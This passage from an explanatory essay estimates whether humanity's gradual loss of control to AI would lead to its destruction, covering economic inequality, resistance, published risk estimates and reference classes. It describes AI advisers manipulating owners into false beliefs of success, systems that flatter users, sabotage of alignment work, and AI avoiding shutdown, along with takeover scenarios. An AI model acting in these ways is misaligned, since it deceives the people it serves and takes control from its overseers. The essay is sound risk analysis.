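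The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion about wealth in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They argue that accumulating capital has so far limited its own effect on inequality. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, there will always be a robot to use the next hammer, and nearly all income will go to whoever owns the robots.

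The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. In the United States it is 0.42 before redistribution. Trammell and Patel think that full automation could raise it to about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Many people would start with no investments through which to share in the growth, since 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. The rich also tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the gap could keep widening.

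If a few thousand families kept control, nearly every human would have lost it, even though humanity as a whole had not. The danger to everyone else would then depend on those families. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. He argues that elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have no incentive to support a basic income, and might eventually see no reason for the masses to exist. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Unlike the colonists, these elites would begin as fellow citizens under a common law, but Carvalho expects that bond to break as they withdraw from the rest of society.

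Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep most of what they earn to get them to work. They also dispute that citizens must be useful to keep their political power, since people can also have power because they could do a great deal of damage. Physical fitness used to be a by-product of work, and when work became less physical, people had to start going to the gym. Trammell and Patel think societies could likewise find a deliberate way to spread power once work no longer spreads it.

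Relying on the ability to do damage is risky, because a stronger party has most reason to suppress a weak group that can still cause trouble. Taxing capital is safer but difficult, because owners can invest elsewhere. A country that taxed robots when others did not might soon have few left, especially if capital earned high returns. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the second after the first raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year, she will hold twice as much in the second as in the first after about a decade. If it earns 100%, this will take less than a year.

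### Whether owners would stay in charge

Owning something does not guarantee control over it. Duvenaud compares future owners to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but largely missed out on the new wealth. Kings also went from holding absolute power to being figureheads.

These examples support the claim that owners can lose control, but count against the claim that losing it leads to destruction. England's aristocrats lost their dominance but, by Duvenaud's account, became only a little poorer, if at all. However, the industrialists who displaced them were also human and did not need the food that kept the aristocrats alive.

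A shrinking share of the economy would not necessarily make humans poor. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from 100% to 1%, humans would be ten times richer in total. They would be in danger only if the price of necessities rose faster than their incomes, or if somebody took their share.

In Christiano's scenario, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. AI Impacts objects that people already own far superior software without being disempowered, but this offers little reassurance about investors who cannot tell what their systems are doing.

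Zvi Mowshowitz expects most owners to end up in roughly this position. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he argues that people will get the best results by giving an AI system a goal and leaving it alone, and that those who insist on understanding each decision will be too slow. He also expects some people to set their AI systems free on purpose. Mowshowitz is replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks a lasting system of checks and balances is far more likely than AI systems around the world conspiring against humans. Mowshowitz answers that people will lose control even without a conspiracy if each company and government separately removes them from its decisions.

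Davidson replies that this only disempowers owners if their AI systems are dishonest or have different goals from them. An owner could ask a truthful AI adviser, far cleverer than any human, whether she was about to lose everything, and it would tell her. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, so they could agree to stop a race that would ruin them all. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each ten times more likely than every human losing power even though AI systems reliably do what people want.

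An AI system can do exactly what its user wants and still serve people badly, because the user may be an organisation. A company may pursue growth that none of its managers would choose for its own sake, and a manager who objects may lose her job to someone who doesn't. AI systems that serve such organisations faithfully make them better at what they already do, including the parts that harm people. They may also replace staff whose consciences would have led them to refuse harmful work.

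Davidson himself builds a stronger version of the argument and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but aren't fully on people's side. Customers prefer systems that flatter them. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that making paperclips because an AI system wants to is as good a use of resources as any. Truthful systems remain on sale, but few people want them, and those who do own a smaller share of the economy every year.

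This version depends on people not wanting to know the truth for a long time. It also depends on AI systems staying moderately misaligned while millions of them work on making AI more trustworthy. Davidson thinks they would more likely either solve the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and sabotage would bring back the older worry about AI systems that seize power.

### Whether people would resist

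People who were losing their jobs and influence would probably not accept it quietly. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Both accounts include feedback that makes the decline worse, but none that slows it. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the rural labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Workers displaced by AI will often be skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

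This is a fair criticism of forecasts in which people do nothing, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Luddites failed against an industry that still needed workers, and an industry that needed none would have less reason to make concessions.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that opposition would come too late or have too little leverage. A country that held AI back could fall behind its rivals, so the most powerful economies might end up being those whose people had the least influence. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to do it. He adds that protest may provoke repression. A state can put up with people blocking roads when most of them have to be at work in the morning. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, governments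 would feel forced to restrict protest, and they would no longer need people to move about freely.

Resistance itself could also be dangerous. A process that begins without a struggle may later lead to one, because a group that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to fight this year. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come before powerful AI arrives, from what people do because they expect it.

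### How far delegation has gone

People have already handed some decisions to machines. Kulveit and colleagues noted in January 2025 that algorithms were making some choices in product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that AI systems were drafting contracts and analysing legal documents. But they judged that individual humans still guided most economic activity.

People can delegate a task without losing control of it. A manager who delegates a project can still cancel it, change its aims or give it to somebody else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that test, the share of work that AI systems do matters less than whether people could take the work back. Taking it back becomes harder if nobody remembers how to do the work, or if a company that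 took it back would go bankrupt.

A few researchers have begun to measure disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort people's picture of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though these were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. The study calls these effects situational disempowerment and distinguishes them from the lasting, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone can think clearly in every conversation with an AI system and still lose her job and political influence.

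For the structural kind, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that AI systems produce, the share of major company decisions they make, and how complicated laws have become. Kulveit and colleagues don't know what level of any of these would be dangerous.

### Whether gradual change is safer

When change is slow, people can see what is going wrong and correct it. Davidson thinks this makes gradual disempowerment less urgent than a sudden takeover. By the time a coup is visible, it may be too late to stop, and the plotters will fight anyone who tries. If people are losing influence gradually, they will understand the problem much better in a few years than they do now, and they may have capable AI systems to help them. They would also all have a reason to act if the change threatened everyone.

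People could also use the time to negotiate guarantees while others still need their work and their votes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. These guarantees face the commitment problem again. Workers can win a generous basic income by threatening to strike, but in 20 years the threat may no longer work. An early guarantee would be more likely to last if it gave people something hard to take back, such as widely spread ownership of the AI companies, and if those companies relied on the same property law that protected people's shares.

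But slow change can also make the danger harder to notice. Christiano suggests there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether AI systems served the public worse than today's corporations and officials do. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how governments could focus on visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, while people's role in the economy gradually shrank unnoticed.

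People may also lose the ability to recover long before anyone is hurt. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who wrote in early 2025 that human extinction was probably 10 to 20 years away, but irreversible loss of control could be only one to five. Forecasts like this are little more than educated guesses. But if the order is right, people could live in comfort for a decade or more after losing their last chance to change course, and they might well take that comfort as evidence that the critics had been wrong.

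A gradual transition therefore lowers the risk only if people act on early signs that will be ambiguous. It probably does lower the risk somewhat, since a society with years to respond has more options than one with days. How much it helps depends on how long the transition takes. Mowshowitz warns that "gradual" here means gradual compared with a sudden takeover, and he reports an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that the whole process could take 5 to 10 years.

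This also explains why Barnett limited his worry to the long term. Early AI systems depend on people for power, repairs and customers, and humans still make up most of the world that matters to the economy. His comparison with hunter-gatherers applies only once humans are a small part of a much larger world. But "long term" here refers to an amount of change, which could take many years or few. Suppose land and energy run short after the economy has doubled ten times, to about a thousand times its current size. At the current growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy doubles about every 23 years, so ten doublings would take about 230 years. If it doubled every year, they would take ten years. A country that votes every four years would hold about 57 elections in the first case and two or three in the second.

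## Turning powerlessness into a probability

A forecaster who has worked out how likely humans are to lose control, and when, still has to estimate what would happen to them afterwards. Let L stand for humanity losing control and D for its destruction within some stated period. The total risk is then

P(D) = P(L) × P(D given L) + P(no L) × P(D given no L)

The last term is there because humans who keep control could still destroy themselves, for instance in a nuclear war.

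Suppose P(L) is 50%. If losing control brings a 5% chance of destruction, loss of control contributes 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. A 25% chance contributes 12.5 points, and a 95% chance contributes 47.5. If humans who kept control had a 2% chance of destroying themselves, that would add one point in each case. Three people who agree that humanity has a 50% chance of losing control could therefore estimate the total risk at 3.5%, 13.5% and 48.5%.

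People can also reach the same total from opposite beliefs. Someone who thinks humanity has a 95% chance of losing control, and then a 5% chance of being destroyed, puts the existential risk from this route at 4.75%. Someone who thinks the chances are 5% and then 95% gets the same result. The first person has more reason to work on how AI systems will treat people once those systems are in charge, and the second on preventing AI systems from taking charge.

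Carlsmith's 95% is the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. People can survive an existential catastrophe, so we cannot use that figure as P(D given L).

### Breaking the risk into steps

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the problem further. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive the next few thousand years:

- AI systems never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
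- Humanity bans the research that would make them powerful enough.
- Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would do it.

Humanity is lost only if all four safeguards fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets a risk of 66%, while an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. Here, a ninefold difference in each safeguard's chance of working produces a 6,561-fold difference in risk.

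The first two safeguards determine whether very powerful AI arrives, and the last two determine what happens if it does. Cappelen and his colleagues point out that even if the chance of its arriving is only 20%, the last two must succeed at least 75% of the time to keep the total risk under 5%.

Their definition of not surviving excludes mere loss of control. If AI systems held political power but people still ran their own lives, humanity would count as having survived. That brings the estimate closer to P(D) than most published figures, though the definition also counts people as not surviving if they live on without any meaningful choice over their own lives.

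The estimated risk can depend on whether someone lists the steps to destruction or the steps to survival. If ten things must all happen, each with a 90% chance, the probability that they do is about 35%, so the risk of destruction is 35% if those things lead to destruction and 65% if they are needed for survival. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed something like this in a dispute between forecasters. The group most worried about AI began its summary of its own position by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of that position omitted this claim.

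### Small yearly risks over a long time

Any estimate of D needs a period. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h stays constant, the chance of destruction over T years is

1 − exp(−hT)

| Yearly hazard | Over 50 years | Over 500 years | Over 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
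| 1% | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A yearly risk of 0.1% would be hard to notice in a lifetime, but a permanently powerless group faces it every year. For the total risk to stay below 10%, the yearly risk must be below about 1 in 4,700 over 500 years, or about 1 in 9.5 million over a million years. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that humans who survive only because hostile AI systems keep failing to destroy them would need to be lucky again and again.

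The total stays lower if the group can stop being powerless. Suppose that each year it also has a chance r of escaping the danger for good, perhaps by regaining control or by winning a guarantee that nobody can take back. The chance that destruction comes before escape is

h / (h + r)

If each year a group has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed and a 0.4% chance of escaping its powerlessness, its chance of eventually being destroyed is 20%. If it has no chance of escape, its destruction is eventually certain. Much of the danger comes from powerlessness being permanent, so a forecaster who thinks the yearly risk is tiny should still ask how the group could escape.

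The hazard may also fall as the group learns more about the stronger party. Suppose the stronger party is equally likely to be benign, in which case it would never harm the group, or hostile, in which case it has a 2% chance of destroying the group each year. The average risk in the first year is 1%. The group would survive a century alongside a hostile party only about 14% of the time, so after a century of peace the chance that the party is hostile falls from 50% to about 12%, and the yearly risk falls to about 0.24%. The total risk over the full 500 years is about 50%, compared with 99% if the yearly risk had stayed at 1%.

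This reasoning works only if a hostile party would have acted during the peaceful years. If AI systems had no use for farmland in their first century, they would leave farmers alone whether or not they cared about the farmers, so a century of peace would not be evidence of goodwill. The hazard could rise with time as land and energy became scarce, much as it did for England's working horses once engines could replace them.

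### Risk per year or per unit of change

A yearly risk estimated from slow periods of history may be far too low for a fast one. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, there is a 0.5% risk that somebody takes what the weaker group lives on. The risk over ten doublings is then about 4.9%. At today's growth rate, ten doublings would take 230 years, so the yearly risk would be roughly 0.02%. If they took only ten years, the total risk would still be about 4.9%, but a forecaster who applied the old yearly rate would get about 0.2%, which is more than 20 times too low.

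Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, makes an adjustment of this kind when he compares AI with the rise of intelligent species. He assumes that superhuman AI would act faster than humans did, so he uses estimates of computing speed to convert ten or fifty years of AI activity into a longer stretch of human history. Caplan's calculation for emulated brains follows the same logic by counting risk per generation of ems.

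Some risks don't increase when the economy grows faster. An asteroid is no more likely to hit the Earth in a year when the economy doubles than in a year when it stagnates, so its risk should be counted per year rather than per doubling. Growth also can't continue indefinitely. Five hundred doublings would multiply the economy by about 10^150, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Anyone who applies a risk per doubling to the next 500 years therefore has to say when the doublings stop and what risk remains after that.

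### What the published estimates measure

Several researchers and groups have estimated the probability of disaster from AI, though not all of them were estimating the same event. Christiano published his estimates in 2023, Ryan Greenblatt gave his in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), and Duvenaud gave his in the interview with Wiblin. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compared sceptical and worried forecasters. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers.

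| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Almost all within 10 years of powerful AI | 22% |
| Christiano | More than half of humans die, from any cause | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Redwood Research | Human extinction, *if* misaligned AI takes over | Within 300 years of the takeover | 25% |
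| Duvenaud, in Wiblin | Loss of almost everything he values | By 2100 | 70–80% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse because of AI | By 2100 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (concerned) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction, loss of half the population, or very low well-being because of AI | 1,000 years | 30% (sceptics), 40% (concerned) |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, through failure to control AI | No limit | 10% (median), 19% (mean) |

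**Christiano.** His estimates are the only ones here that fill in the whole formula. Of the 20% chance that most humans die, he attributes 11 points to AI takeover and 9 to other causes, such as more destructive wars. Most humans therefore die in half of takeovers (11/22) and in about 11.5% of futures without one (9/78):

0.22 × 0.50 + 0.78 × 0.115 ≈ 0.20

The 20% is the chance that most humans die within ten years, so it leaves out later deaths under AI rule. "Most humans" means more than half, so the 20% is not the probability of extinction. The 46% for a ruined future is more than twice as high because it also includes takeovers that most people survive and another 15 percentage points for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or a society that drives itself crazy.

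All these figures assume that people make a realistic effort to prevent disaster. Christiano estimated a 15% chance that human-built AI systems would take over, but about 50% if nobody made such an effort. He warned that his guesses were so imprecise that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

Greenblatt's figures are already conditional on a takeover, so they estimate P(D given L) for one kind of loss. He expects about half of living people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Most of the extinction risk, 15 percentage points, comes from AI systems expanding their industry until the Earth is no longer habitable. He assigns about 4 points to systems that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5 to deaths in the takeover itself.

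He expects humans to survive most AI takeovers because he thinks it about 85% likely that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. The systems might care a little about humans, or expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for sparing humans. He allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because rival systems were racing each other, so the chance of survival is 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. A commenter who accepts the structure of this argument puts the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10–15%. At 12%, the chance of survival falls to about 10%, and most takeovers would lead to extinction.

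Greenblatt's estimate does not apply to gradual disempowerment, because he excludes cases where AI systems gain power by paying for it and largely keep their side of the deals. We therefore can't infer from his numbers whether people who sold their influence year by year to companies run by AI systems would be in more or less danger than victims of the takeovers he considers.

Duvenaud puts the chance of doom at 70–80%, but he counts the world as doomed if almost everything he values is gone by 2100, even if people are "not literally dead". They might, for example, exist only as poor digital copies that nobody runs. He also counts a future in which fairly interesting beings have replaced most of humanity. When Wiblin asked what his figure would be if he thought such a competitive future was good, it fell to 5–10%, mainly the chance that one stable power would impose the wrong values on everyone.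 His forecast stayed the same, and only the standard for judging it changed. His 70–80% therefore isn't a chance of human extinction, and the gap between it and Christiano's 22% doesn't show that the two disagree about takeovers.

**The Forecasting Research Institute.** Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions, and 11 specialists worried about AI. Over eight weeks in 2023, the groups read, argued and revised their forecasts. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the 20% does not represent AI experts in general. In the institute's larger tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

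The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which humans live comfortably under AI rule would not count.

In a separate question about loss of control, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants by what year they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as large an advantage over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics still gave a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, so doubts about AI's abilities don't explain their later date. Some argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, and that AI would need strong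 physical abilities to do severe harm.

The sceptics' 0.12% is weak evidence that a powerless humanity would be safe, because it covers only the period to 2100, when most of them expect humans to remain in charge. When asked about a wider range of harms over 1,000 years, they gave 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. A constant hazard that produced 30% over 1,000 years would produce about 2.7% by 2100. Their 0.12% is far lower, partly because the 2100 question covered fewer harms, but perhaps also because they expect the danger to grow after AI displaces humans.

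The groups also disagreed about questions relevant to P(D given L), such as how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Few of these disagreements will be settled soon. The most promising test was whether METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

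The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked some researchers how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Salib and Goldstein cite the mean answer, 19%, but the median was 10%. Other researchers got a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. A broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes, so the wording, or which researchers saw each question, affected the answers substantially.

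The question also combines the two events that the inference needs to separate. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. One may expect extinction in nine out of ten of the cases she has in mind, while the other expects humans to remain alive but powerless in nine out of ten. Their estimates of P(D given L) would then be 90% and 10%. Averaging such answers therefore can't show whether powerlessness leads to destruction, however many researchers take part. A survey could instead ask for the chance that humans permanently lose control, and then for the chance that they die out if that happens.

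### Which past cases belong in the comparison

Another approach is to start from how often similar events have ended in disaster. Forecasters call the set of similar events a reference class. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of measures from several classes and found that they supported a chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 of anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. These are some of his averages for a 50-year period:

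| Reference class | What counts as a disaster | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Species that face a more capable newcomer | Extinction | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | 2.3% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. He also estimated that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources. On these figures, humans can expect to lose a good deal of control even if they are unlikely to die out. We can't calculate P(D given L) from the two ranges, because an expected share of resources is not the probability of an event.

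The figure for inventions may seem odd, since no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction that starts the record with half a disaster and half a safe outcome. After n cases without a disaster, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is about 6% if there have been seven threatening inventions and about 0.6% if there have been 80. Grilo's comparison has the same problem, because the result depends on how far back the count goes. Counting the 20 or so handovers between generations since 1524 gives 2.4% for the next one, while counting all 8,000 since *Homo sapiens* appeared gives about 0.006%. The handovers also overlap and resemble one another, so they are far from 8,000 independent tests.

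Most of these classes provide little evidence about P(D given L). Asteroids and faulty cars, for example, don't compete with people for land or other resources. To test whether powerlessness leads to destruction, we need cases in which a weaker group lived alongside a stronger party, and a record of whether the weaker group survived. Past generations don't qualify when the comparison spans 500 years, because they died before the stronger party existed.

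Even the record of other species requires a judgement about which species to count. According to earlier research that Freitas-Groff cites, about half of large mammal species died out after humans arrived. He notes that humans are one of eight living great ape species and that, as far as he knows, the other seven have never driven a species to extinction. Dividing one half by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

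The undivided 50% is the better comparison for P(D given L), at least for large mammals, because P(D given L) is conditional on the newcomer having already taken control. Gorillas have never dominated the Earth, so their harmlessness is no guide to what a dominant species does. Division makes sense for estimating how dangerous a clever new species usually is.

If P(L) is again 50%, these cases would contribute very different amounts to the total risk:

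| Weaker group | Share destroyed | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous societies of Brazil under colonisation | About 75% | 37.5 points |
| Large mammals after humans arrived | About 50% | 25 points |
| All mammals, projected over the next century | About 16% | 8 points |
| Vertebrates since 1500 | About 1% | 0.5 points |

The rows cover different periods, from a century to tens of thousands of years, so they are not strictly comparable. Converting them to yearly risks would not help much, because most of the losses came in bursts after a stronger group arrived. The rows also count separate peoples and species, whereas humanity is a single large population spread across the world.

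Freitas-Groff acknowledges the objection that this method ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class it likes. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low number. In his results, the more weight people give to what humans have done to animals, the more they should worry. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar division between a concerned group, who started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, and sceptics, who started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

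Choosing a reference class also means taking a view on the disputed premises. Someone who compares humans with Liechtenstein assumes that law and trade will restrain AI systems, or that those systems will not want what humans have. Someone who compares humans with the peoples of the Amazon assumes the opposite. Past frequencies cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what AI systems will be like.

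A forecaster who is unsure can spread the weight over several classes. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that AI systems will treat humans as large states treat small ones, with a 1% risk of destruction. She gives 20% to a risk like that of mammals today, at 16%, and 10% to a risk like that of Brazil's indigenous societies, at 75%. Her estimate of P(D given L) is then

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.75 ≈ 11%

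Moving 10 percentage points of weight from the safest class to the most dangerous raises the average to about 19%. The result also depends on the kind of average. Freitas-Groff's 6.7% for species is an ordinary weighted average. He also reports a geometric average of about 0.5%, which is lower because it gives much more influence to very low figures. The ordinary average is the right one when the classes stand for different things AI systems might turn out to be, because a one-in-ten chance of a 75% risk adds 7.5 percentage points, however safe humans would be in the other nine cases.
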